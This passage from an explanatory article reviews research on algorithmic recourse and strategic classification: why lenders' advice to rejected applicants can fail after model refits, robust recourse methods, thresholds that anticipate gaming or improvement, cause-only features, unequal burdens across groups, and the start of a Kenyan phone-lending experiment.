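The 2022 paper also shows how likely improvement-focused advice is to get someone accepted. Let γ be the chance that the advice makes the person qualified, t the model's threshold, and η the chance that the model accepts them afterwards. If the model is right about followers on average, their average score is γ. Accepted followers score at most 1, and rejected ones at most t, so γ cannot exceed η + (1 − η)t. Rearranging gives

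η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With a threshold of 50%, advice that makes 95% of followers qualified gets at least 90% of them accepted. If the advice makes only 75% qualified, the guaranteed minimum falls to 50%, and if it makes only 50% qualified, there is no guarantee. To make a meaningful promise, an operator therefore has to recommend larger changes than the minimum.

The burden falls on applicants, since earning a degree takes far longer than filling out a GitHub profile. For someone who needs a job soon and can reapply before the next refit, filling out the profile may be the better choice. König and colleagues accept that gaming can be justified when a model serves a morally questionable purpose. They also suggest giving people who want to contest a decision a separate explanation of how the model reached it, including any effect features it used.

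The operator needs causal knowledge that it may not have. The individualised version requires every causal equation, and the subpopulation version requires the diagram and the absence of hidden common causes. In the lender's own diagram, socioeconomic status is such a cause, because it affects both education and repayment. The earliest paper in this line, *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021), has a similar case, in which minivans predict a low insurance risk only because defensive drivers tend to own them. If the insurer advises people to buy a minivan, a refitted model no longer lowers their predicted risk for owning one. Correlated features are thus as unsafe to recommend as effect features, although the later theorem does not cover them.

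The 2021 paper also points out that people may follow advice selectively, whereas the 2025 analysis assumes that every rejected applicant does exactly what the advice says. If mainly the most determined applicants complete a degree, following the advice becomes a sign of determination, and followers may do better than their features suggest. Followers may do worse if they are mainly the most desperate borrowers. Either way, the refit can change the model, even if the lender's decisions and advice use only causes.

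An operator that keeps its applicants' histories can also use a model that the 2022 paper proposes for people who reapply. It uses their earlier features and the advice they followed, as well as their current features. In the degree example, the model would distinguish the two kinds of graduate and continue to accept the original graduates, 55% of whom are qualified. It would still reject the followers, because only 18% of them are qualified.

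## Protecting people who acted on earlier advice

The engineers who earned a degree did what the company advised, and an accurately refitted classifier still rejects them. An operator that has to refit anyway must decide what to do for people who have already acted on its advice. Advice also fails for reasons unrelated to people following it, and the earliest measurements are of those failures.

### Updates that break advice for outside reasons

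Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, used three pairs of datasets:

- *Time:* bail records from 1978 and 1980, with about 8,500 people in each.
- *Place:* student records from Jordan and Kuwait, with 129 and 122 students.
- *Correction:* 900 German credit records before and after researchers corrected errors in them.

For each pair, they trained a model on the first dataset and worked out advice for the people it rejected. They then trained the same kind of model on the second dataset and counted how often it would reject someone who had followed the advice exactly. Nobody in the data had acted on the advice, so recourse itself caused none of the failures. The table shows the share of advice that failed when it came from the method of Wachter and colleagues:

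| Model | Bail (time) | Students (place) | Credit (correction) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 98% | 66% | 4% |
| Random forest | under 1% | 76% | 37% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | under 1% | 57% | 24% |
| Linear support vector machine | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Small neural network | 91% | 50% | no advice found |
| Larger neural network | under 1% | 30% | 0% |

Nearly all of the old advice can fail under a more accurate model. On the bail data, logistic regression's accuracy rose from 94% to 95.4% between the two versions of the model, and 98% of the advice failed. Causal recourse did not reliably help. On the credit data, 96% of the causal advice failed with a random forest and none failed with logistic regression.

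These rates don't carry over from one setting to another. Upadhyay and colleagues later used the same advice method, kind of model and pair of credit datasets, and 46% of the advice failed instead of 4%. The student data are also tiny, and few operators would replace a Jordanian model with a Kuwaiti one. A lender can get a more relevant figure by running the procedure on its own past models.

Rawal and colleagues also derive a formula for linear models. Suppose the margin by which advice takes people past the decision boundary is exponentially distributed with an average of 1/ρ. If an update then moves the boundary by δ in the stricter direction, the share of advice that fails is 1 − e^(−ρδ). With an average margin of 0.1, 39% of the advice fails after a move of 0.05, and 86% fails after a move of 0.2. Most methods for generating advice look for the easiest change that gets someone accepted,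 so they leave almost no margin.

### Advice with a safety margin

*Robust recourse* builds in a margin on purpose. Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, choose the advice x″ that does best under the least favourable update:

minimise over x″ the maximum over δ in Δ of ℓ(f_{w+δ}(x″), 1) + λ c(x, x″)

Here w is the current model's weights, δ is an update's change to them, and Δ is the set of changes the operator considers plausible. The loss ℓ penalises advice that falls short of acceptance, c is the cost to the applicant, and λ sets how much that cost counts. The ROAR algorithm finds the update in Δ that most increases the loss on the current advice, adjusts the advice to counter it, and repeats until the advice settles.

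Suppose a lender uses only savings, in thousands of dollars, and accepts an applicant if 0.5 × savings − 5 is at least 0. An applicant with savings of 8 needs to reach 10. If the advice has to hold however the weight on savings changes within a limit, the applicant must save more:

| Largest change in the weight | Lowest possible weight | Savings needed | Extra savings for this applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
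| 0 | 0.5 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 12.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 16.7 | 8.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 50 | 42 |
| 0.5 | 0 | no amount is enough | – |

Upadhyay and colleagues found a similar price on real data. The table compares ROAR with the method of Ustun and colleagues for logistic regression. Cost is the sum of the changes in all features:

| Data | Advice still valid after the update | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
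| German credit, corrected | 53% → 94% | 0.85 → 3.13 |
| Small business loans, later years | 16% → 98% | 1.50 → 3.14 |
| Portuguese students, another school | 43% → 67% | 5.29 → 10.88 |

The paper's introduction says that ROAR achieves this without substantially increasing how much applicants have to change, but here they have to change two to almost four times as much. The increase was smaller compared with Wachter and colleagues' method, and on the business loans ROAR required slightly less change.

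Some of the extra effort people must make comes from the algorithm, because ROAR works by small adjustments and can settle on advice that is not the best available. *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Kayastha, Gkatzelis and Jabbari, 2024) gives the first method that provably finds the best robust advice for linear models and logistic regression when every weight can change by up to α. Even so, the effort required can rise steeply as the share of valid advice approaches 100%.

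Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change*, instead limit the total change across all weights to α. They measure the "price" of advice, which combines the applicant's effort with the penalty for falling short under the worst update. Letting every weight change by α raised this price by 14–210% for logistic regression and made it at least 19 times as high for neural networks. However, advice designed for the total limit also protects against much less change. With 28 features, letting every weight change by α permits 28 times as much total change. They state their optimality result for a family of distance measures, but their proof assumes that the worst update changes a single weight. That is generally true only for the sum of the changes, which is the measure they tested.

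Other methods define the risk differently. For example, *Robust Bayesian Recourse* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2022) guards against shifts in the data that lead to a new model. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) reports that worst-case methods are commonly criticized as too conservative because they assume the worst update for whatever advice they give.

### A dropped feature is not a small change

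ROAR is based on the assumption that regular updates bring "small (and not drastic)" shifts. Upadhyay and colleagues limited the change to 0.1 in their tests on real data. When a lender removes a feature because people are gaming it, the weight on that feature falls to zero. If the weight was 0.5, a margin for changes of 0.1 gives no protection.

Robust advice can make the loss worse. If a hiring model rewards GitHub activity, ROAR may recommend that an applicant add more activity than the current model requires. If the company then drops the feature, none of that work counts toward the applicant's score. The company could include the feature's removal in Δ, and ROAR would then have to recommend something else. But that amounts to deciding not to give advice about GitHub, which the company could have done directly.

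Ordinary updates can also exceed the limit. Kyaw and colleagues tested advice for small businesses against a model trained on data from a later period. ROAR sometimes offered a better trade-off than their optimal method, and they suggest that the real model had moved much further than their α allowed.

Operators often know something about the next model, such as whether they are about to tighten their policy. Kayastha and colleagues let the operator supply a prediction of it, and choose advice that balances two shortfalls:

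β × (shortfall under the worst update) + (1 − β) × (shortfall if the prediction is right)

In the savings example, suppose the lender expects the weight to rise to 0.6. The applicant then needs savings of only 8.3, compared with 12.5 for advice that must still work after any change of 0.1. Trusting the prediction fully (β = 0) is risky. In their experiments, the advice got much worse as the prediction error grew. They suggest basing the prediction on how recourse will shift the data, but leave this to future work. Such a prediction would let a lender plan for the removal of a gamed feature.

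### Fifty rounds of advice and refitting

Robust recourse treats the update as something that happens to the advice. Altmeyer, Dobiczek and colleagues (2023), in *Endogenous Macrodynamics in Algorithmic Recourse*, simulate updates that the advice itself brings about. Each of 50 rounds goes as follows:

1. The operator gives advice to a random 5% of the people who still have a negative label.
2. They follow it exactly, and the simulation changes their label to positive.
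3. The operator continues training the model on the altered data.

Nobody joins or leaves the population. The experiments used four artificial datasets and three real ones (two on credit and one on California house prices), with 5,000 records from each real dataset.

Plain counterfactual advice brings people to the decision boundary, where only about half of the original labels were positive. Altmeyer and colleagues give all these newcomers positive labels, so refitting moves the boundary towards the people the classifier used to reject. Later applicants then need smaller changes, and a bank would lend to more people who are less creditworthy on average. König and colleagues found the reverse, because in their simulations the followers' labels showed whether they were really qualified. Treating every follower as a true positive resembles a lender training on its own decisions, and Altmeyer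 and colleagues acknowledge that it is a simplification.

Altmeyer and colleagues measured the damage on a test sample of people who never received advice. They used the F-score, which is high only if most of the people the model accepts are actually positive and it accepts most of the people who are. On artificial data with overlapping classes, the score fell by 5–10 percentage points even with the least harmful kind of advice. The final models classified up to a quarter of the people differently from the original models. On the real data, the largest average drop was more than 10 points, for credit card defaults. The simplest model, logistic regression, generally deteriorated most.

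They tried three remedies, all of which take followers further past the boundary:

- Require a predicted chance above 50% before the advice counts as sufficient.
- Penalise advice that leads to positions where a positive label would surprise the current model.
- Pull the advice towards the average person with a positive label.

On the overlapping data, these remedies reduced the shifts at least as well as the best existing methods. The results on real data were weaker, although the second remedy limited the loss of performance on two of the three datasets. Like robust recourse, each remedy requires more effort from the applicant. Altmeyer and colleagues argue that applicants should share this burden, since an operator that bears all of it may stop offering recourse. But the simulation can't show whether the extra effort makes anyone more creditworthy, because it gives a positive label to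 everyone who follows the advice.

### When places are limited

Advice can fail even if the lender doesn't refit the classifier. Suppose the lender in the improvement version of the score example can fund only half of its applicants. A fifth of all applicants follow the advice, raise their scores to 0.5 and become qualified. The half with scores above 0.5 still rank higher and get all the loans, so no one who followed the advice gets one.

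Fonseca, Bell and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Right Expectations*, simulated this kind of competition over 50 rounds, starting with 100 applicants. In each round, the ten highest scorers won a place and left, the rest received advice to reach the lowest winning score, and 8 to 12 new applicants arrived. *Recourse reliability* is the share of people reaching the earlier threshold who then win a place. If 20 people reach it and 6 of them win, reliability is 30%.

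When everyone who acted landed exactly on the threshold, reliability tended to fall over time in every setting. It came close to zero when the advice was fairly easy to follow and at least nine newcomers arrived per round. The threshold itself hardly moved, but more and more people were tied at it. (The paper's summary says that reliability falls when advice is *harder* to follow. Its definitions and detailed results support the opposite.)

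When people could overshoot or undershoot the advice, its reliability varied widely. In some of these cases, the threshold fell because there were fewer newcomers than places, so the advice still worked, but people who followed it had made more effort than they needed to. The threshold stays the same only if the number of people who reach it equals the number of places, which rarely happened.

Jabbari asks whom the lender should advise and how high it should tell them to aim. In his model, the lender accepts a fixed share of applicants, and the people it accepted the first time compete again. Across four real datasets and two artificial ones, advising rejected people to reach the old threshold got hardly any more of them accepted than giving no advice, even though they had to make an effort to follow it.

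Higher targets helped more of the initially rejected people get in. On Californian income data, with 40% of people accepted, Jabbari raised the limit on each person's effort from 0.25 to 1.5. The share of initially rejected people who got in rose from 9.6% to 51.4%, and the average effort rose from 0.05 to 1.11. Giving everyone the same target got about the same share in with an average effort of 0.61.

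But these successes displace other people. If 51.4% of the 60% who were rejected get in, they take 31 of every 40 places, so about three quarters of the people accepted the first time lose theirs. Jabbari's measures of cost and success count only the people who were initially rejected.

Telling some people not to try can spare them wasted effort. On one artificial dataset, advising everyone who could reach their target, instead of a selected group, more than doubled the effort spent on failed attempts (from 0.050 to 0.121 per rejected person) but raised the share who got in only from 13.9% to 14.4%. But selection can be uneven. On census data, the selective policy advised 84% of eligible men and 67% of eligible women.

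Real applicants also need time to act. In *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse*, Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues (2025) design advice that should hold for a chosen number of rounds. Through trial and error in a simulated population, their program learns which target score to recommend. Advice to reach the latest threshold was about 40% reliable. The program could raise this to 95%, but as the period grew from one round to five, fewer people carried out the advice and reapplied. Ceccon and colleagues describe the advice as guaranteed for the period, but acknowledge that the learning method has no theoretical guarantee of finding such a solution.

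### What an operator can do about old advice

The lender can **honour its advice for a fixed period** by promising to accept anyone who completes it by a certain date. The cost depends on how many of them repay. If 50 out of 100 default, and each default costs nine times what a repaid loan earns, the lender's net loss equals its earnings on 400 repaid loans. The lender can therefore afford this promise mainly for advice that makes people likely to repay. When places are limited, it also has to reserve some or take them from applicants with higher scores.

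Rawal and colleagues call it critical that operators honour the advice they give, but they don't test a way of doing so. The closest test is the simulation by Ceccon and colleagues, where advice stays valid for longer because people are told to make larger changes, not because the operator promises to honour it.

**The lender can score reapplicants with the old model.** This also helps people who reached the old standard in some other way, and it lets the lender refuse someone whose debts have grown since the advice. In the gaming version of the score example, suppose 30 of 1,000 applicants followed the lender's advice to reach 0.5. If the lender keeps the old threshold only for them, it makes 30 bad loans, compared with 200 if it keeps the threshold for everyone.

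Two people with identical records may then get different decisions, and people have a reason to apply early just to be judged under the old rule. The lender must also maintain and monitor two models. None of the simulations above tests this proposal.

**Lenders can date their advice and state its odds.** A letter could say that the advice reflects the model in use in March, and that seven in ten people who followed similar advice would still have qualified a year later. The lender can estimate that figure by checking old advice against its later models, as Rawal and colleagues did with their pairs of datasets. If the past models date from before the lender gave advice, the estimate will miss failures caused by people following the advice. When places are limited, Fonseca and colleagues suggest forecasting the threshold from the number of newcomers, the number of reapplicants and how much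 reapplicants usually improve, all of which an operator can measure. Stating honest odds takes the lender little effort, but the applicant still bears the risk. Neither paper tests how people respond to stated odds.

**Withholding advice on effect features** has the most direct support, from simulations in which König and colleagues refitted models on the true outcomes of people who followed advice. The lender needs causal knowledge to do this, and some rejected applicants will get advice that is harder to follow, or none. It doesn't help people who have already acted on advice about an effect feature, so the lender would still need one of the other measures for them.

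### What the law requires

A lender that withholds advice may still have to give its reasons for refusing an applicant. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles refused applicants to specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, these must be the principal reasons and must reflect the factors the lender actually considered. If a poor bill-payment record was one of those reasons, the lender has to name it, even though the applicant could improve the record by having a relative pay the bills, without becoming a safer borrower. The lender can add that the record is a sign of risk and recommend a different change.

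The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this right requires explaining the procedure and principles actually applied. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The 2023 Consumer Credit Directive adds a right to human intervention and an explanation when a lender assesses creditworthiness automatically.

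These duties all concern a decision the lender has already made. None of them requires it to approve an applicant who later fixes the stated problem. But a lender that words its advice as a promise might be bound by contract law or by rules against misleading consumers.

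## Anticipating the response instead of chasing it

A lender that can predict how applicants will respond to a rule can choose one that works well after they respond, instead of waiting for their responses and refitting. For example, it can set the threshold high enough to allow for the response, or use only features that cause the outcome. For the first, it has to know in advance how much applicants can change their features, and for the second, which features are causes.

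### Setting the threshold for the expected response

In the gaming version of the score example, a threshold of 0.70 exactly offsets the response and makes no errors, whereas repeated refits stopped at 0.60 with an error of 10%. But qualified people who score between 0.5 and 0.7 must then make an average effort of 0.1 to be accepted.

Hardt and colleagues proved in their original paper that, for a broad class of costs, an operator can get arbitrarily close to the accuracy it would have if nobody responded. Shrivastava and colleagues work out the necessary shift for a score that adds up several features. Let acceptance be worth β to an applicant, and let one unit of feature j cost α and add w to the score. Nobody spends more than β, and the cheapest way up is to put everything into the feature with the highest w/α. The most that anyone can gain is therefore

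S = β × (the largest value of w/α)

and the lender adds S to its threshold. Suppose a loan is worth $300 to an applicant. A year of education adds 10 points and costs $5,000, while closing a credit card adds 3 points and costs $100 in inconvenience. The budget buys 0.6 points through education or 9 points through cards, so the threshold has to rise by 9 points. The shift depends on the feature that is cheapest to exploit, even if that feature has a small weight.

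The lender also has to estimate the reach correctly, meaning how far applicants can raise their scores. In the gaming version, if applicants can actually raise their scores by 0.3, a threshold of 0.70 admits unqualified people whose original scores were between 0.4 and 0.5. If they can raise them by only 0.1, it rejects qualified people who started between 0.5 and 0.6. The error is 10% in both cases. Measuring the reach takes an experiment, such as the Kenyan one in the next section.

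In the improvement version, thresholds of 0.50 and 0.70 both classify every applicant correctly, so accuracy gives no reason to choose one over the other. However, 70% of applicants end up qualified at 0.50, compared with 50% at 0.70. The total effort is the same, since in both cases a fifth of applicants make an average effort of 0.1 each. The outcomes differ because the applicants who make that effort at 0.50 become qualified through it, while those who make it at 0.70 were already qualified.

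Góis and colleagues break the tie by subtracting a small ε from the lender's objective for every correct rejection, because a bank needs good borrowers and doesn't make its money by turning away bad ones. With any ε above zero, the lender in the improvement version prefers 0.50.

### The best threshold when people partly improve

Most real scores leave the outcome uncertain, and then accuracy does favour one threshold. Shrivastava and colleagues' ordering, in which the best threshold under improvement lies between the naive one and the one for pure gaming, is easiest to see in a noisy variant of the score example. Let the chance of repaying rise smoothly with the score, from 12% at 0.3 through 50% at 0.5 to 88% at 0.7 (the formula is 1/(1 + e^(−10(s − 0.5))) for a score s). Anyone who raises their score then repays as often as people who already had the new score:

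| Threshold | Loans granted | Qualified applicants | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (ignores the response) | 70% | 54.3% | 18.1% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 54.6% | 11.5% |
| 0.67 (lowest error) | 53% | 53.8% | 10.2% |
| 0.70 (assumes pure gaming) | 50% | 53.3% | 10.5% |

With a threshold of 0.50, the movers stop at a score where only half of them repay. A higher threshold makes them climb to a score where more of them do. But with a threshold of 0.70, the lender turns away an applicant at 0.48, who has a 45% chance of repaying now and would have an 85% chance after climbing to 0.67. The best threshold balances these two effects.

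Shrivastava and colleagues also prove that the threshold for pure gaming never has a higher error than the naive one, even if people do improve. The choice between them affects only two groups. Under the naive threshold, people just below it would climb to it and repay half the time, so accepting them is wrong half the time. The stricter gaming threshold rejects them where they are, which is wrong at most half the time. People just above the naive threshold get a loan under both rules, but the stricter one makes them climb to a position where they repay at least as often.

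From this they conclude that a lender unable to estimate outcomes after the response can safely assume pure gaming. This holds for the error rate if the lender knows the reach. But in the table, a fifth of all applicants lose their loans under the safe choice. The guarantee also fails if the lender overestimates the reach. With a true reach of 0.1 in the improvement version of the original example, a threshold of 0.70 wrongly rejects 10% of applicants, while 0.50 still makes no errors.

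### Estimating outcomes before anyone responds

To find the best threshold and weights, a lender needs outcomes that do not exist yet. Shrivastava and colleagues estimate them from old records:

1. Set aside part of the data and fit a model of the chance of repaying, η(x), to people who have not responded.
2. For a candidate classifier, calculate which applicants would move, and to which position x′.
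3. Leave good recorded outcomes as they are. Change a bad outcome to a good one with probability (η(x′) − η(x)) / (1 − η(x)).
4. Adjust the classifier to reduce its error on these outcomes, and recalculate the moves after every adjustment.

If someone moves from a 40% to a 70% chance of repaying, the formula in step 3 gives 0.3/0.6, or one half. Of 100 such people, 40 would already have repaid and half of the other 60 now would too, which makes 70.

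The method assumes that everyone's chance of repaying depends on the same weighted sum of their features, with no negative weights, both before and after they change those features. It therefore counts an applicant whose relative pays the bills as a better risk. Shrivastava and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption "is not testable from pre-deployment data".

They compared four linear or neural classifiers on four real datasets and an artificial one, with simulated responses. The method that anticipates only gaming is an existing one, and the neural network follows the work of Attias and colleagues on improvement. The table shows the error after people respond:

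| Data | Ignores the response | Anticipates only gaming | Network of Attias and colleagues | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, older census data | 62.4% | 15.5% | 17.9% | 15.8% |
| Home equity credit | 38.9% | 32.5% | 25.7% | 22.0% |
| Bar exam | 5.3% | 30.1% | 5.5% | 4.7% |
| Income, newer census data | 40.6% | 19.5% | 36.1% | 6.4% |
| Artificial | 36.6% | 21.1% | 8.1% | 6.3% |

On the newer income data, 2,310 of the 9,784 people in the test sample went from a bad outcome to a good one under the new method, compared with 725 under the method that anticipates only gaming. A lender that assumes every response is gaming may miss out on a lot of improvement.

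Some of the largest gaps are weak evidence about anticipation. Rejecting everyone in the older income data would be wrong only 23.9% of the time, and accepting everyone in the bar exam data only 9.1%. The 62.4% and 30.1% come from versions that give both outcomes equal weight, which the researchers used because the unweighted versions gave everybody the same decision. The method that anticipates gaming also used a different cost of moving from the one the simulated people faced.

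More seriously, the simulation drew the new outcomes from the same fitted model that the new method trains on, so it was unlikely to expose wrong assumptions about what counts as improvement. The features in the newer income data are age, weekly hours and schooling, and the model lets people raise all three at a cost, even though people can't choose to be older. The results show that the algorithm solves the problem as modeled, but not whether the model fits real applicants.

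### Using only cause features

A lender that knows its causal diagram can take the simpler approach of dropping every feature that does not cause the outcome. Góis and colleagues prove that a classifier built this way can make no errors after people respond, no matter how much further they can move than expected. Their worked example, adapted to a lender, shows how.

Income is spread evenly from −1 to 1. Half of the applicants come from wealthy families, but the lender cannot see which ones. Applicants from wealthy families repay if their income is at least −0.5, and the rest repay if it is at least 0. Education does not affect repayment, but it tends to be higher in wealthy families. If an applicant's income is between −0.5 and 0, the lender cannot tell from income alone whether they will repay.

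Suppose the lender uses only income and sets the threshold at 0. If people can raise their income by 0.5 or more, everyone in the ambiguous range moves up to 0, where both kinds of applicant repay. People below −0.5 either stay where they are and are rightly rejected, or climb to 0 and repay too. The table compares this rule with the best linear rule on the old data, which also uses education:

| Rule | Nobody responds | Reach of 0.2 | Reach of 0.5 |
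|---|---|---|---|
| Income and education, fitted to old data | 7.7% | 9.6% | 16.2% |
| Income only, threshold at 0 | 12.5% | 7.5% | 0% |

Education is useful for prediction as long as nobody responds, because it is related to family wealth. With a reach of 0.2, a rule that uses both features and anticipates the response would still do slightly better than income alone (6.3% against 7.5%). Góis and colleagues show that the best linear rule in this example abruptly drops education once the reach passes one third.

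Dropping education makes the classifier causal, but it also has to be strict. On the old data, any income threshold between −0.5 and 0 gives the same 12.5% error rate, so an ordinary fit might well produce −0.5. With a reach of 0.5, everyone would then get a loan and a quarter of them would default. In fact, nobody in this example changes their education, because raising income is the easier way to get accepted. Most of the 16.2% are people who raised their income enough to get the loan but not enough to repay it.

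The theorem requires that hidden causes stop mattering above some income and that everyone in the ambiguous range can reach that income. In practice, borrowers at every income lose jobs, fall ill and divorce, so a lender can at best hope for a range where defaults are rare.

For outcomes that stay uncertain everywhere, Góis and colleagues split the cross-entropy after the response into three parts:

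- *Incomplete information error* comes from not knowing the hidden cause. It is larger if the lender discards features that reveal something about it.
- *Transfer error* comes from applying a model fitted before the response to people who have responded.
- The rest is uncertainty that would remain even if the lender knew the hidden cause.

The best classifier that uses only cause features has no transfer error, because the chance of repaying at a given income stays the same. If the hidden cause is binary, such as whether a family is wealthy, this classifier's incomplete information error is at most 0.69. A classifier that uses every feature starts with less incomplete information error, but its transfer error has no upper limit.

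The lack of a limit on the loss is less serious than it sounds, because the loss grows slowly. Suppose a lender requires a predicted 99% chance of repayment, and applicants alter their education until they reach it, although only half of them will repay. The average loss on these applicants is 2.3, compared with 0.69 for an accurate prediction of 50%. Raising the requirement to 99.9% increases the loss to 3.5, while the share of wrong decisions stays at one half.

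In simulations with one cause feature and one correlated feature, the cause-only classifier had a large advantage when the correlated feature was easy to change, and a slight disadvantage when the cause was easy to change. Góis and colleagues saw the same patterns when they took applicants' incomes and ages from a real credit dataset and generated everything else. Age was the correlated feature, so the simulated applicants could change their age as well as their income. Card fraud simulations by Horowitz and Rosenfeld showed that cause-only classifiers do not always have an advantage.

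### What a gamed feature is still worth

The same comparison is possible for an effect feature, such as the record of bills paid on time. Take 1,000 applicants, half with high incomes and half with low ones. Of the first group 80% would repay, and of the second 40%. Among people who would repay, 90% have a clean record, and among people who would default, 20% do:

| | Clean record | Poor record |
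|---|---|---|
| High income | 360 would repay, 20 default | 40 would repay, 80 default |
| Low income | 180 would repay, 60 default | 20 would repay, 240 default |

The most accurate rule accepts everyone with a clean record and misclassifies 140 people, or 14%. If the lender drops the record and instead accepts everyone with a high income, it misclassifies 300, or 30%.

Now let some of the 380 people with poor records have a relative pay their bills. Of these 380, 320 would default. The table shows the error of three rules, if gaming is equally common among people who would repay and people who would default:

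| Share of poor records cleaned up | Accept clean records | Accept high incomes | Require both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.0% | 30.0% | 26.0% |
| 25% | 20.5% | 30.0% | 27.0% |
| 50% | 27.0% | 30.0% | 28.0% |
| 75% | 33.5% | 30.0% | 29.0% |
| 100% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |

Dropping the record works better than relying on it only when more than 62% of the people with poor records game it. Even then, requiring both a clean record and a high income works at least as well as dropping it. A lender that finds some gaming should therefore reduce its reliance on the record before dropping it altogether.

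These figures leave out the main advantage of using only causes, which is that people redirect their effort toward those causes. If 200 applicants with low incomes respond to the income rule by reaching a high income, and then repay 80% of the time like others with that income, the lender is wrong about 40 of them instead of 80, and the rule's error falls from 30% to 26%. This depends on how many people can raise their income, and doing so is usually far harder than getting a bill paid.

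### Who bears the cost

All of these rules make the lender more accurate by requiring more of applicants. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) measure this added demand by the average social burden on qualified people. They note that creditworthy Americans already open credit lines on a schedule just to improve their scores.

They prove that if outcomes are fixed and better-looking features cost more to obtain, any rule that is more accurate than the naive one also imposes a higher burden. As the threshold rises from the naive level, accuracy improves up to the threshold that fully offsets gaming, and the burden rises all the way. Beyond that point both get worse. In the gaming version of the score example, where a loan is worth 0.2 to an applicant, the choice looks like this:

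| Threshold | Error | Average burden on qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 0.70 | 0% | 0.04 |

Moving to 0.60 achieves half of the accuracy gain with a quarter of the burden. Milli and colleagues argue that an operator should usually choose something between the two extremes, an option that most earlier work did not consider.

Góis and colleagues object that this harm arises in a model where features do not cause outcomes. If features do cause outcomes, a stricter rule can turn would-be defaulters into borrowers who repay, which benefits the borrowers too. They model this by giving each accepted applicant a gain δ, then subtracting the cost of changing features and, for anyone who defaults, a further loss δ₂.

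In the income example with a reach of 0.5, a loan is also worth 0.5 to an applicant. The rule fitted to old data gives applicants an average payoff of about 0.38 − 0.16δ₂, where δ₂ is an applicant's loss from a default, and the strict income rule gives them 0.31. Applicants are better off on average under the strict rule once δ₂ exceeds about 0.43, or some 85% of the loan's value.

The objection is weaker than it appears, because it depends on the loss from default, δ₂, as much as on causation. Góis and colleagues prove that if δ₂ is zero, applicants lose when the lender starts to anticipate them, even if features do cause outcomes. If δ₂ is large enough, applicants can gain on average without any causation. In the gaming version of the score example, moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 leaves them better off on average if the loss from a default exceeds the loan's value of 0.2. In these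 two examples, causation lowers the default loss above which applicants gain on average from 100% of the loan's value to about 85%.

Averages also don't show who gains. In the gaming version, the gain goes to people who would have defaulted and are now refused loans, while the qualified people between 0.5 and 0.7 do the extra work.

### When some people can move further than others

The burden also falls unevenly across groups. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) study two groups that face the same classifier but different costs of responding to it, such as wealthy students who can pay for test preparation and poor students who cannot. They find that the operator's best rule wrongly accepts some members of the advantaged group and wrongly rejects some members of the other.

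Suppose that in the gaming version half of the applicants (the advantaged group) can raise their scores by 0.3 and the other half (the disadvantaged group) by 0.1. Every threshold from 0.60 to 0.80 then misclassifies 10% of applicants, and the lender can only choose how the errors are divided between the groups. At 0.60, all the errors are loans to unqualified people in the advantaged group. At 0.80, they are all rejections of qualified people in the disadvantaged group, and 40% of that group's qualified members get no loan. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan will choose 0.80.

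Helping the disadvantaged group to respond seems an obvious remedy, but Hu and colleagues prove that such a subsidy can leave both groups worse off. The score example can show this too. Take a lender that minds rejecting good applicants slightly more than accepting bad ones, so that it picks the lowest of the equally accurate thresholds. A subsidy doubles the disadvantaged group's reach to 0.2, and the lender responds by raising its threshold from 0.60 to 0.70. The table counts a loan as worth 1 and subtracts the effort:

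| | Lender's error | Advantaged group, average gain | Disadvantaged group, average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can change their score | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unequal reach, no subsidy | 10% | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Unequal reach, with subsidy | 5% | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The subsidy does not help any more members of the disadvantaged group get loans, and more of them now have to work to get one. Only the lender gains from it, and everyone would have been better off if scores could not change. But a lender more worried about defaults keeps its threshold at 0.80 with or without the subsidy, and the subsidy then helps the disadvantaged group.

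Evidence from credit scores suggests that the unevenness matters in practice. Milli and colleagues show that the gap in burden between groups can widen as an operator becomes more accurate, using data from the credit-scoring company FICO as an illustration. *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) used 116,000 FICO scores of White Americans and 16,000 of Black Americans, with a separate threshold for each group. Even classifiers that met standard fairness measures put a higher burden on Black applicants. Separate thresholds can reduce the gap, but Hu and colleagues point out that operators can rarely apply different rules to legally protected groups.

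Using only cause features does not remove this problem, because the zero-error result of Góis and colleagues assumes that everyone can change their features by the same amount. Suppose half of the applicants in their income example can raise their income by 0.5 and the other half by only 0.2. The threshold of 0 then makes no errors in the first half, but in the second half it rejects 7.5% of applicants wrongly, since they would have repaid.

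## Testing an update on real people

Nearly all the studies described so far used a formula to predict how people respond to a classifier. Real people misread rules, ignore them and talk to each other, so a lender that relies on a formula may choose the wrong threshold or give the wrong advice. An experiment can measure the response directly, but few researchers have run one.

### The Kenyan phone experiment

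In Kenya, many people borrow small sums through apps that score them by how they use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, built a similar app and tested it on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. The app recorded over 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to a prediction of their income, intelligence or another characteristic.

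The figures below come mostly from a later version of the paper, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025). Participants got a new task every week, and chance decided who got which:

- In control weeks, they received a flat payment, so the app recorded their normal phone use.
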